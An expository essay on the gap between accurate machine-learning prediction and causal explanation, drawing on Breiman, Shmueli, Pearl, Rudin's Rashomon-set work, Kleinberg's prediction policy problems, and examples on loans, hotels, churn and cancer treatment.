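# Prediction or explanation: what accurate learning algorithms leave out, and when that matters

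## What it means to predict and what it means to explain

When air pressure over a region falls, the mercury in a barometer drops, and a storm often follows soon after. Someone who watches only the mercury can therefore forecast storms fairly well, even though the mercury doesn't cause them. The fall in pressure causes both the drop in the mercury and the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes this example from a 1969 work by Jeffrey and uses it to argue against the idea that one event causes another simply because the second regularly follows the first.

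A prediction estimates an unknown outcome from known inputs, and is judged by its error on new cases. A causal explanation describes what produces an outcome, so anyone who gives one is also making a claim about what would change if somebody intervened. The barometer predicts the weather but does not explain what causes it. The same is true of much of machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a model to past records instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, makes this distinction for statistics as a whole and complains that researchers commonly mistake success at one task for success at the other.

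Some invented numbers make the difference exact. Suppose that the pressure is low on 20 days in 100, that a storm follows 70% of low-pressure days and 10% of the rest, and that the barometer gives the right reading 95% of the time. A storm then follows about 60% of low readings and about 11% of high ones, so the readings are useful for predicting storms. Now suppose that somebody pushes the dial to "low" by hand every morning. Storms come on 22% of days, as they would have anyway. In the usual notation, P(storm | reading = low) is 0.60 and P(storm | do(reading = low)) is 0.22, where "do" marks a value that somebody has set rather than observed.

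Manipulating a barometer also makes its forecasts worse. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a dog that can press a button to raise the barometer's reading. After a press, the reading carries no information about the pressure. An input that predicts well when left alone can therefore stop predicting once somebody has a motive to change it. Careful manipulation can also test whether the reading causes storms. If an experimenter set the dial with a randomising device, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* suggests, the readings would no longer correlate with storms.

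Druzdzel and Simon (2013), in *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks*, concede that the notion of causality is "technically not useful" when prediction is the sole aim, but they worry about policy. A government that knows only that cholesterol in food is correlated with heart disease can predict how a ban on fatty products would change people's diets, but not how it would affect heart disease.

They also show that a causal account contains information a forecast can lack. They write one equation for the share of drunk drivers on the road, one linking drunk drivers to accidents, and one linking accidents to the death rate among the people involved. Replacing the first equation with the sum of the first and third gives a different set with exactly the same solutions, so the two sets agree on every forecast. If the state then makes seat belts compulsory, an analyst using the original set changes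 the equation for deaths and leaves the others alone. In the new set, deaths appear in two equations, one of which matches no single mechanism, and the analyst has no way to tell what to change.

### How a learning algorithm arrives at a forecast

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function that turns an input into a prediction, with parameters that come from past measurements. Training fixes those parameters. A bank that wants to forecast defaults might take 100,000 old loans, set aside a fifth of them, and let the algorithm adjust the parameters until the model's outputs fit the recorded outcomes of the rest. The bank then measures the finished model's errors on the held-out loans, because a model could score perfectly on its training cases just by storing them.

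The learning procedure does not favour inputs that cause the outcome. An input may also result from the outcome or share a cause with it, and *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a model can exploit all three kinds of association equally well.

One common measure of success on held-out cases is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For loans, this is the probability that a random defaulter gets a higher risk estimate than a random borrower who repaid. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving them all would not change it. The invented barometer above has an AUC of about 0.75, counting ties as half. Its AUC would be the same if the needle drove the weather, provided the records looked the same.

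### Three things that go by the name of explanation

Suppose the bank's model gives a poor score to a man who holds three credit cards, and the bank refuses him a loan. If he asks why, he may want to know what makes borrowers default, how the model got from his details to that score, or what reason the bank owes him as the person affected by the decision. People use the word "explanation" for an answer to any of these questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

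An analyst at the bank might open the model and find that it subtracts points from anybody with more than two cards. She then has a correct model explanation, an account of how the model gets from its inputs to its output. Molnar uses this rule in *Importance of Interpretability* to show how little may follow from such an explanation. The applicant can cancel his third card, get the loan and then take out a new card. This raises his score without changing his probability of repaying. So the analyst can explain the score without knowing why people default. If she doesn't tell the applicant the rule, he has been given no reason for his score.

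An economist might have established that losing a job makes people miss payments, which would causally explain many defaults. But that finding would not explain this man's score or why the bank turned him down, since the bank's model may contain nothing about employment.

The bank may be able to give him everything the law requires in one line. Under the official commentary of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender must disclose its principal reasons for a refusal, and these must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, but it "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". A letter citing the number of credit cards could meet that standard even if the man learned neither how many points he lost for the third card nor whether cards have anything to do with default. For the letter to be accurate, somebody at the bank still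 has to know a little about the model, namely which factors counted.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

The analyst can find her answer more easily in some kinds of model than in others. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to see how it reaches its outputs. It might be a list of half a dozen if-then rules or an additive model, which uses a separate curve to assign points for each input, such as income, age or number of cards, and then adds up the points. Anyone can look at the curve for cards and see where it bends. The explainable boosting machine is a modern additive model in which a learning algorithm fits the curves to the data. A black box is a model whose workings a person cannot follow, either because they are too complex, as in a neural network with millions of parameters, or because the owner keeps them secret.

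A post-hoc explanation describes a black box using a separate method after training, usually one that approximates the model. Two common methods are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). LIME makes many small changes to one applicant's details, records how the black box responds, and fits a simple model to those responses. SHAP takes the difference between the applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the inputs. Each input's share is its average contribution across different combinations of the other inputs.

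Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that if a simple approximation matched the black box completely, the black box would have been interpretable all along and the approximation unnecessary. So the approximation either differs from the black box somewhere, or nobody knows whether it does. Even a faithful one, they write, "explains the model, not the world". Suppose that LIME marks age as important to a loan decision. Age might affect whether people repay, stand in for something else that does, or reflect an old bias in the bank's records. It might also have no statistical relation to default. A model can use age to correct another input, for instance by comparing an applicant's savings with what is usual at that age, and LIME will then correctly mark age as important to the model.

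Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, showed the gap between prediction and explanation using small artificial datasets whose causes they had set. They trained a standard predictor on each dataset, computed SHAP scores, and compared these with how the outcome would change if each input were changed. An input caused by the outcome got a high SHAP score, although changing it would have had no effect on the outcome. (In lending, calls from a debt collector would be such an input.) Another input got a low score despite its large effect on the outcome, all of which passed through a second input that the model was also given. SHAP worked as intended in both cases, because it measures what the predictor uses.

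### Readable is one thing and causal another

These distinctions do not line up neatly, because a model can be simple and readable without being causal. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind the "do" notation, once read a famous paper as though they did. In that 2001 paper, the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures of statistical modelling and urged his colleagues to care more about predictive accuracy. Pearl thought one culture described data and the other modelled the process that generates the data. He changed his mind when he reread the paper nineteen years later. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Pearl (2020) concluded that both cultures describe data and differ in whether a person can interpret their models, as with regressions, or cannot, as with deep networks and forests of decision trees.

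On this reading, whether a model is readable is a separate question from whether it explains. A regression of storms on barometer readings is easy to read, but it doesn't show that pushing the needle won't change the weather. Pearl grants readable models only the potential for a causal interpretation, and someone still has to supply the causal knowledge. Readability depends on a model's form, so even a false model can be readable. In an example from Gambhir and colleagues, Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its true value or the value 1.

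Black-box algorithms can also be useful within a causal analysis. Pearl suggests that a causal model should first determine which quantity to estimate and how to remove bias from the estimate. An uninterpretable algorithm can then, in his view, safely handle the prediction, while the causal model provides the interpretation.

Pearl published his note with an exchange of letters in which Ying Nian Wu, a statistician at the University of California, Los Angeles, questioned the need for such a sharp distinction. Wu wrote that all models predict, and that a causal model merely predicts for cases whose distribution differs from that of the training data because somebody has intervened. Pearl answered that this lumps together questions that need different information. Nobody can answer a question about an intervention without experimental data or assumptions about such data, whatever algorithm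 they use.

Whoever is right about the vocabulary, Wu's remark points to the wider problem of distribution shift, which is any difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. Moving the needle by hand creates a shift deliberately, but most shifts are unplanned, as when a bank trains its model in good years and then uses it in a recession.

### What people want explanations for

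People who want an explanation as well as an accurate forecast usually have a further use in mind. The first is choosing an action. A doctor or a minister wants to know what will happen if she does something, so the relevant explanation is causal. The second is adapting to new conditions, on the argument that someone who knows why a pattern held can better judge whether it will hold elsewhere. The third is foreseeing failure, a benefit claimed mostly for explanations of models. Molnar imagines engineers who learn that a self-driving car recognises bicycles mainly by their two wheels. They would then wonder about bicycles with bags hanging over the wheels before the car encountered one.

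Explanations have these uses, but Molnar presents a trade-off in which knowing why a model made a prediction may mean accepting a drop in predictive performance. He adds that in some settings, such as film recommendations, the explanation may not be worth having. Openness can also cause problems, as with the man with three credit cards, because an applicant who knows the rule can get round it. A practitioner needs to know how much accuracy she would actually lose by requiring an explanation, and whether the kind of explanation available suits her purpose.

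## Theory: why the best predictor and the best explanation can differ

*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), the paper that Pearl reread, is still the usual starting point for arguments about what accurate models leave out. Breiman pictured nature as a closed box. Inputs such as a patient's age and blood pressure go in one side, and an outcome, such as whether the patient survives, comes out the other. An analyst has records of both but cannot look inside. The analyst may want to predict the outcome for new patients or to learn how nature links it to the inputs, and Breiman thought that most of his colleagues did both badly.

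### Two ways of modelling a closed box

Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians began by assuming a form for the process that turns inputs into outcomes. They might suppose that the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, estimate the weights from the data, and interpret those weights as facts about nature. Breiman called this data modelling. The other 2%, along with many people outside statistics, practised what he called algorithmic modelling. They treated the process as unknown, looked for any function that predicted outcomes well from the inputs, and judged it by its accuracy on new cases.

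Breiman came to prefer the algorithmic approach during thirteen years as a consultant. In one project, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know whether a compound contained chlorine without paying a chemist to study its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments. Breiman built a decision tree, a branching series of yes-no questions drawn from a pool of 1,500 about spectra. It was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the man first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

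Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from a data model describe the model's mechanism, and hold for nature only if the model resembles nature. He recalled a study of whether a university paid women less than men. The analysts fitted a linear equation for salary using gender and 25 other variables, found a statistically significant weight on gender, and treated it as strong evidence of discrimination. Nobody had checked whether a linear equation could have produced those salaries. Even if they had, the standard tests might not have revealed a problem. When Breiman simulated data with seven inputs and a known amount of curvature, those tests didn't reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme.

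He drew two further lessons from machine learning: that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that accuracy conflicts with simplicity, which he called the Occam dilemma. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. A random forest grows perhaps a hundred trees, with some randomness in each, and combines their predictions by vote. In his tests, a forest cut the error in recognising printed letters from 12.4% to 3.4%, but cut the error in predicting diabetes only from 25.3% to 24.2%. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model worked. He believed that an accurate black box could yield more reliable information about nature than a simple equation that fitted badly.

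### When leaving out a real cause improves a forecast

Breiman's data modellers went wrong because they assumed the wrong equation. Shmueli shows that explanation and prediction can part ways even when the analyst has the right one. She starts from a standard formula for the average squared error of a forecast on new cases:

expected prediction error = noise + bias² + variance

The noise is the error that would remain even if the analyst knew the true equation. The bias is the error that comes from giving the model the wrong form, and it would persist even if she averaged her forecasts over many samples. The variance measures how much her forecasts would vary from sample to sample because she estimates the model from limited data. Someone who wants an explanation tries to remove the bias, while a forecaster wants the smallest total error and will accept some bias if that reduces the variance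 by more.

Suppose that an outcome has two causes, each with a variance of 1, and that the correlation between them is 0.8. Raising the second cause by one unit raises the outcome by 0.2. The noise also has a variance of 1. The forecaster can include both causes or only the first. Shmueli gives a general condition for when the shorter model predicts better, and for a single omitted cause it becomes:

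noise variance > n × (effect of the omitted cause)² × (share of its variance that the included cause does not account for)

Here n is the number of cases in the sample. The last term is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, so leaving out the second cause helps when n × 0.04 × 0.36 is less than 1, which happens when there are fewer than about 70 cases. With 50 cases the product is 0.72 and the forecaster does better without the second cause, but with 200 cases it is 2.88 and she does worse.

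Omitting the second cause adds 0.0144 of squared bias to the error per case, however large the sample. Including it adds 1/n of variance, because its effect has to be estimated. That is 0.02 with 50 cases but only 0.005 with 200. Omitting the cause therefore improves prediction when its effect is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. With 50 cases the standard error is about 0.24, and if the noise follows a bell curve, roughly one sample in five would give the effect the wrong sign.

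The shorter model is nevertheless a bad account of the causes. Because the two causes move together, the estimated effect of the first includes part of the effect of the second, which makes it too high by 0.16 on average. If the first cause's real effect is 0.5, the estimate will be about 0.66. A minister who used this model to decide whether to act on the second cause would have no estimate of the benefit, and she would be wrong to conclude that the cause has no effect because the model omits it.

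But the gain in accuracy is small. With 50 cases, the omission lowers the expected error by about half of one per cent. Shmueli's argument shows that a false model can predict better than the true one, and that this is most likely when the data are noisy, the omitted effects are weak, the inputs are strongly correlated and the sample is small. It doesn't show that the difference is often large. This particular advantage also disappears with more data, though a forecaster with no record of the air pressure could still rely on the barometer.

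Shmueli concludes that explanatory power and predictive accuracy are two dimensions, and that researchers should report how a model does on each. Her extreme example is Ptolemy's astronomy, which sailors kept using to navigate long after astronomers had shown that its theory was wrong.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even if the most accurate model were the true one, an analyst couldn't recognise it by its accuracy if many others predicted almost as well. Breiman called the existence of many models with similar accuracy the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. An analyst who wants the best linear equation using five of 30 inputs has about 140,000 combinations to choose from, and many will usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration, and the only input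 that appears in more than one has a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

More flexible models have the same problem. When Breiman removed a random 2 or 3% of the training cases, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only its random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

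In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, to predict who would default on a loan. Their models ranked borrowers about equally well, so they measured how much each one relied on particular inputs by scrambling one input at a time and recording how much the model's error rose.

| Model | AUC | Outside risk estimate scrambled | Credit inquiries in last six months scrambled | Share of revolving credit in use scrambled |
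|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.789 | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine | 0.799 | +15% | +1% | +12% |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 0.806 | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The differences in AUC are well within the variation between test samples. Yet an analyst who had fitted only the logistic regression would probably have told the bank that the share of credit in use mattered most, while one who had fitted only the additive risk model would have said that it didn't matter, and both would have described their own model correctly. The inputs presumably overlap, since an outside risk estimate is likely to draw on much of the same credit history, so a model that relies heavily on one gains less predictive accuracy from another.

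Machine learning researchers call a closely related problem underspecification. The data and the training procedure don't determine which of several models should result, and the held-out test can't determine it either. Rudin and colleagues recount that D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated this in large industrial tasks, including reading images of eyes and skin and predicting risk from health records. Even changing the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the chance elements of training, could greatly alter how the finished model behaved. Two models that tie on the test may therefore differ, without anyone having chosen the difference, on cases unlike those in the test.

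Del Giudice, in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, argues that scientists often ignore this difference. They commit the fallacy when they use a model optimised for prediction to explain, without considering how the optimisation may have made it a worse explanation. He takes his examples from neuroscience. Researchers often use algorithms that deliberately bias a model so that it doesn't fit the accidents of one sample, as the forecaster did when she dropped the second cause, and the resulting model may be unrealistic by design. Other predictive models are too complex to interpret. And because different algorithms introduce different biases, two research groups with similar data can get equally good predictions and conflicting explanations.

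### Why many good models may include a simple one

Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue that data modellers could not know that their equation was the right one. Other researchers have since used it to dispute his claim that accuracy requires complexity. They reason that if many models predict well, some of them are probably simple.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as all models in a given class whose training error is within a small tolerance θ, such as one percentage point, of the lowest training error in that class. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the class that falls inside this set.

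They then consider a complex class of models that contains a simpler class. In the easiest version, the simple models are a random draw from the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a draw of 526 is enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that the best simple model comes close to the best complex one, within a margin that depends on the sample size. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156. A small class is therefore more likely to contain a good model when the Rashomon set is larger. The three researchers call the example artificial, and in practice nobody chooses simple models at random.

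The more realistic version replaces the lottery with two assumptions. The first is that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ of it, where distance measures how much the two models' outputs differ. For example, a staircase with enough steps can follow a smooth curve as closely as needed. The second is that error changes smoothly, so that two models a distance δ apart differ in error by at most Kδ, for some fixed number K. A simple model within δ of the best complex one then has an error at most Kδ higher, so it belongs to the Rashomon set whenever Kδ is no greater than θ. A large Rashomon set has room for many complex models that are far apart, each with a different simple model nearby, so it should contain many simple models too.

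A lot depends on the covering assumption. A staircase needs many steps to follow a complicated curve closely, and with that many steps it may no longer be simple. The three researchers acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the range of algorithms and datasets that people use. In their theorems, "simple" means belonging to a smaller or less flexible class of functions, and a loan officer may not be able to read a model from such a class. Even when a good simple model is proven to exist, finding it can be computationally very hard.

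If several quite different algorithms reach about the same accuracy on a dataset without overfitting, its Rashomon set may be large, and the analyst has some reason to search for a simple model. The FICO results above fit this pattern.

### From noise to simpler models

This left open why Rashomon sets should be large. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose that noise in the outcomes is the cause. For example, whether a released prisoner reoffends within two years depends partly on things that no record contains, such as whether he finds a job. Their argument that this noise leads to simple models has four steps.

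Noise first makes a model's measured error less certain. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes, the model is wrong on 26% of cases, and the variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. The higher variance then widens the likely gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. The analyst sees this gap when she tests on held-out cases, and she responds by restricting herself to simpler models. Semenova and colleagues simulated her choice by adding noise to four real datasets, and the depth of decision tree that did best on held-out cases fell as the noise rose.

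The fourth step is that the proportion of good models rises when the analyst moves to a simpler class. Deeper trees have many more ways to be wrong than right, so allowing them increases the number of bad models faster than the number of good ones. Semenova and colleagues proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions, and observed the same pattern with trees or linear models across 19 datasets. With a high proportion of good models in the new class, the analyst may find that an even simpler class is good enough.

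They also describe a shorter route, in which noise enlarges the Rashomon set even if the analyst changes nothing. In 12 datasets, the number of decision trees in the set grew on average as they flipped more of the outcomes. They concede that the evidence for this link comes mostly from such experiments and that they have no tight theoretical bounds.

The first three steps are close to Shmueli's argument. In both, noise makes a complex model hard to estimate accurately, so a restricted model does better on new cases. But the shorter model's advantage in the worked example disappeared as the sample grew, and the gap in the second step also shrinks with more data. So a hospital with 300 patients has more reason than a lender with ten million loans to expect a simple model to predict better, even if their outcomes are equally noisy.

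### Rudin's reply to Breiman

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who co-authored all three of these papers, states the conclusion most strongly in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025). She argues that a large Rashomon effect and a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity generally can't occur together, so Breiman's two lessons conflict. She holds that the trade-off is an illusion for most noisy problems with data in tables.

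She thinks Breiman saw a conflict because his simple models were too crude. In a linear model, predicted risk can only rise or fall steadily with age, whereas the risk of reoffending falls and then levels off. An additive model can fit that curve and still be short enough to write on one page. Breiman also judged all decision trees by CART, a method he had helped to invent in 1984. CART picks one split at a time by rule of thumb instead of searching for the best tree overall, which would have been impractical on the computers of the day. Modern algorithms can find accurate small trees within minutes. Breiman's failure to find a good simple tree was therefore weak evidence that none existed.

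Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), had already made much the same point in his comment on Breiman's paper. He reported that all his models with between 27 and 36 inputs performed equally well on test data, and that his best scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that Hoadley's case was an exception, but Rudin says it is the norm and cites similar results on newer FICO data. The theory can only establish when to expect such results, so benchmark comparisons are needed to find out how often they occur.

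From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using dispatchers' typed notes and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could understand the regression, so they could point out faults in the data and help her redefine the problem, which eventually made the predictions more accurate. The Rashomon theorems don't cover this benefit, because they take the dataset as given.

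### Where the argument fails

Rudin restricts her claim to noisy problems, and says that neither statisticians nor machine learning researchers understood until recently why this restriction matters. Whether a photograph contains a chair is not random, so there is no noise in the answer for a complex model to overfit, and a large neural network can keep gaining accuracy from details that a short list of rules would miss. Breiman's results fit this distinction in part, since his forest gained a great deal on printed letters and very little on diabetes. They fit less well on his glass identification data, where the forest was wrong 22% of the time but still beat the single tree by more than eight points. Rudin could answer that the tree was grown with CART, which chooses one split at a time and may not find the most accurate tree.

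In the clearest case of failure, which Rudin and colleagues describe, a complicated function produces the outcomes without any noise. The Rashomon set can then be extremely small and may contain no simple model. Anyone who tries to explain a black box after training faces this case, because the black box is a fixed, complicated function whose outputs contain no noise. A simple approximation will therefore usually lose some fidelity. A bank might find a simple model that predicts defaults as well as its black box does, but no simple model that matches the black box.

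A simple model can predict well even when there is little noise. Almost any method does well on a famous set of handwritten digits, because the classes lie far apart. Nor does noise guarantee that a simple model can match a complex one. The beginning of a sentence rarely determines its next word, so language is noisy, although Rudin counts it among the noise-free problems. Yet no model that fits on a sheet of paper predicts language nearly as well as a large neural network. This is probably because the covering assumption fails, meaning that no simple class of functions gets close to the good complex ones. Rudin's remark that neural networks have made no dent in many noisy problems "because they can't" is therefore stronger than her theory supports. For the theory to apply, the outcomes must be noisy enough for the sample size and the simple class must be flexible enough for the problem,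 and an analyst can seldom confirm the second condition without trying simple models.

### A simple accurate model may still not be causal

Rudin disagrees with Breiman about whether an accurate model has to be hard to read. Their disagreement does not affect Pearl's point that a readable model need not be causal. A large Rashomon set makes it more likely that a readable model exists, but it also makes the causal question harder, because many rival models fit the data equally well, perhaps with different inputs. The bank can choose a scorecard that its staff understand, but that choice gives it no reason to believe that this scorecard reflects the causes of default and the others do not.

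Rudin accepts this. Models of reoffending use past crimes to predict future ones, but she thinks past crimes don't cause future crimes, so a causal reading would make no sense. In her view, whether a problem requires causal knowledge depends on what the user has to decide. When it is required, she would use methods other than inspecting a single model. To learn which inputs matter, her group measures their importance across all the good models and across many resampled versions of the data. To learn the effect of a programme for defendants awaiting trial, an analyst can match each participant with non-participants whose recorded characteristics are almost identical, then compare their outcomes.

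Anyone can inspect the matched people and judge whether they are alike, even if the predictive model is complex. But the comparison still assumes that they don't differ in important ways that nobody recorded, and the data can't confirm this. If the participants were more determined to stay out of trouble, for example, the estimated effect of the programme will include the effect of their determination.

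## Theory: which decisions need a cause and which need only a forecast

Estimating an effect from past records requires assumptions that the data can't confirm, so it helps to know which decisions don't need such an estimate. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a policymaker who faces a drought and has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance with one who sees clouds and has to decide whether to take an umbrella to work. A study of rain could help both, but the first needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, while the second needs to know only how likely rain is.

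### A formula for the value of acting

Kleinberg and colleagues write X₀ for the action, Y for the outcome and π for the payoff, which depends on both. A small change in the action then changes the payoff by:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct effect of the action on the payoff when the outcome, Y, stays the same. An umbrella is useful in rain and a nuisance in sunshine, so estimating this term requires a forecast of Y. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is how much the action changes the outcome, and ∂π/∂Y is how much a change in the outcome affects the payoff. Because ∂Y/∂X₀ is a causal effect, an accurate forecast of Y does not supply it.

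Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and the bracket disappears. Suppose carrying an umbrella is 1 point of inconvenience and getting wet is 5. Carrying it is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. The reason for the rain doesn't matter, so the forecaster can use a barometer or one of Shmueli's false but accurate models, as long as the error is small.

A rain dance is useful only through its effect on the chance of rain. If rain is worth 100 points and dancing subtracts 1, the dance is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of rain by more than one percentage point, whether the forecast is 10% or 60%. Some decisions need both a forecast and a causal estimate. For example, the value of extra rain can depend on how much is already coming, since another centimetre is worth a lot in a drought but does harm in a flood.

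### When a forecast is enough

The main example in *Prediction Policy Problems* is hip and knee replacement. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery is painful and takes months, so a patient who dies soon afterwards gets little benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues used the records of 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010 under Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. They trained a model on two-thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest.

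About 4% of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated giving those high-risk patients' operations to eligible people at medium risk who had not had surgery. They estimated that this would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year and free $158 million for patients who would benefit. It would also postpone about 38,500 operations on people who would have survived, nearly four for every futile operation avoided. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the delays do, which a forecast of mortality can't measure.

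The problem needs only a forecast because doctors already know that the operation improves a patient's life for as long as the patient lives. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery might have caused. They also considered whether the riskiest patients might gain the most from surgery. Visits to doctors for joint pain, physiotherapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk, which suggested that the riskiest patients would not gain more than others. So anyone who decides that a forecast is enough has already made the causal judgement that the action barely changes the outcome, and that the action's value is known once the outcome is known.

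Where that judgement is sound, forecasts can be very valuable. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found large benefits at no net cost to the government in all four. They concluded that such algorithms deserve much more research and careful evaluation, though not necessarily that governments should expand them at once.

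### High prices and full hotels

The same data can be enough for one decision and misleading for another. *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey, 2019) gives the example of hotels, which raise their prices as they fill up, so high prices go with full rooms. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* reports that researchers have widely documented this correlation in real hotel data. A hotel chain can use it to estimate how full its competitors are, because they publish their prices but not their occupancy. If the chain used the same correlation to set its own prices, it would wrongly conclude that charging more brings in more guests.

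Suppose a hotel with 100 rooms charges $100 on quiet nights and fills 50 rooms, and charges $200 on busy nights and fills 90. Each extra $10 goes with four more full rooms, so a model fitted to these records forecasts 54 full rooms at $110. Suppose also that raising the price by $10 on any given night empties six rooms. If the hotel relies on the forecast and charges $110 on a quiet night, it will expect revenue to rise from $5,000 to $5,940, but it will fill only 44 rooms and take in $4,840.

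Testing the model on held-out nights would not reveal the problem, because the hotel set its prices the same way on those nights. The forecasting model would get every one of them right. A model that used only the price, with the correct causal slope of six rooms lost per $10, would do much worse. If quiet and busy nights were equally common, it would forecast 100 full rooms on the quiet ones and 40 on the busy ones, and be wrong by 50 rooms every night. Athey points out that economists often accept a worse fit of this kind on purpose. For example, they may use only the price changes that come from a shift in the hotel's costs, because those changes are unrelated to demand.

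A model can sometimes both forecast and estimate a causal effect. If the hotel's model included data on which nights were busy, it could forecast well and still have the right slope for price. But in these records every quiet night has the same price, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of a different one. The hotel would have to experiment, or find a period when it changed its prices for reasons unrelated to demand.

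Chipman (2018), in *Susan Athey*, an account of one of Athey's talks, notes that any pricing specialist would spot the mistake. Such a specialist already knows that higher prices put guests off. Where nobody has that knowledge, a high score on held-out data may be enough to persuade a company to act on the model.

### Who will leave and who can be persuaded to stay

Companies often make a less obvious version of this mistake when they decide which customers to approach. Athey observes that they commonly look for the people most at risk, who may not be the ones an intervention would help.

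Suppose a phone company can afford to make 100 special offers to customers who may leave. Customers in group A have an 80% risk of leaving, and the offer lowers it by only 2 points, perhaps because most of them are moving abroad. Customers in group B have a 40% risk, and the offer lowers it by 15 points. If the company targets the customers most likely to leave, it makes all its offers to group A and keeps 2 customers it would have lost, whereas targeting those the offer affects most would keep 15 in group B. If each offer costs $20 and each customer is worth $300, the company loses $1,400 by targeting group A and gains $2,500 by targeting group B.

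To measure the effect of its offers, the company has to compare customers who received one with similar customers who did not. After 100 offers to group B, 75 customers stay, but 60 of them would have stayed anyway, so only 15 stayed because of the offer. The company can't learn this by counting the customers who stay. A better forecast would not help either, since its estimates of risk are already exactly right.

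Targeting by risk works when people at higher risk also benefit more. If the offer prevented a quarter of the departures in each group, it would keep 20 customers in group A and 10 in group B. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) mentions that doctors expect cholesterol-lowering drugs to help all patients, but to help those at high risk of heart disease more. That expectation is about the drugs' effect, so it needs evidence separate from the forecast of risk. Only field experiments can show how often targeting by risk and targeting by benefit agree in practice.

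### When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

If the phone company's offers work, fewer customers leave than its model forecast, so the model looks worse because it was useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues studied this effect in medicine, where using a harmful model can also make it look better.

In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. It trains a model on past patients, all of whom received the therapy, to predict who will be alive after six months. It then treats only the patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get the therapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn the therapy from the patients it was helping.

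An invented example shows why the hospital might not notice. Suppose 50 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 35 of them survive six months with or without the therapy. Another 50 have fast-growing tumours, and 25 of them survive six months with the therapy but only 15 without it. The new policy reduces the number of survivors from 60 to 50. But the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because the difference in survival between the groups has grown. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would think the model was working better.

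Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved when this happens in a deliberately simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no characteristic. Before the model is introduced, either every patient receives the treatment or none does. Afterwards, doctors treat only patients whose predicted outcome is above some threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors reserve the treatment for patients with good prospects, and it harms neither group, the AUC can't fall. If doctors thereby withdraw the treatment from a group it was helping, using the model harms that group. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on the old records.

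The evidence so far is a proof and simulations, with no data from real patients. In the simulations, harmful models kept or improved their AUC even when the treatment effects were moderate, and sometimes the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Doctors do use prognostic scores this way in small cell lung cancer, to spare patients with poor prospects a treatment that the doctors expect to be futile.

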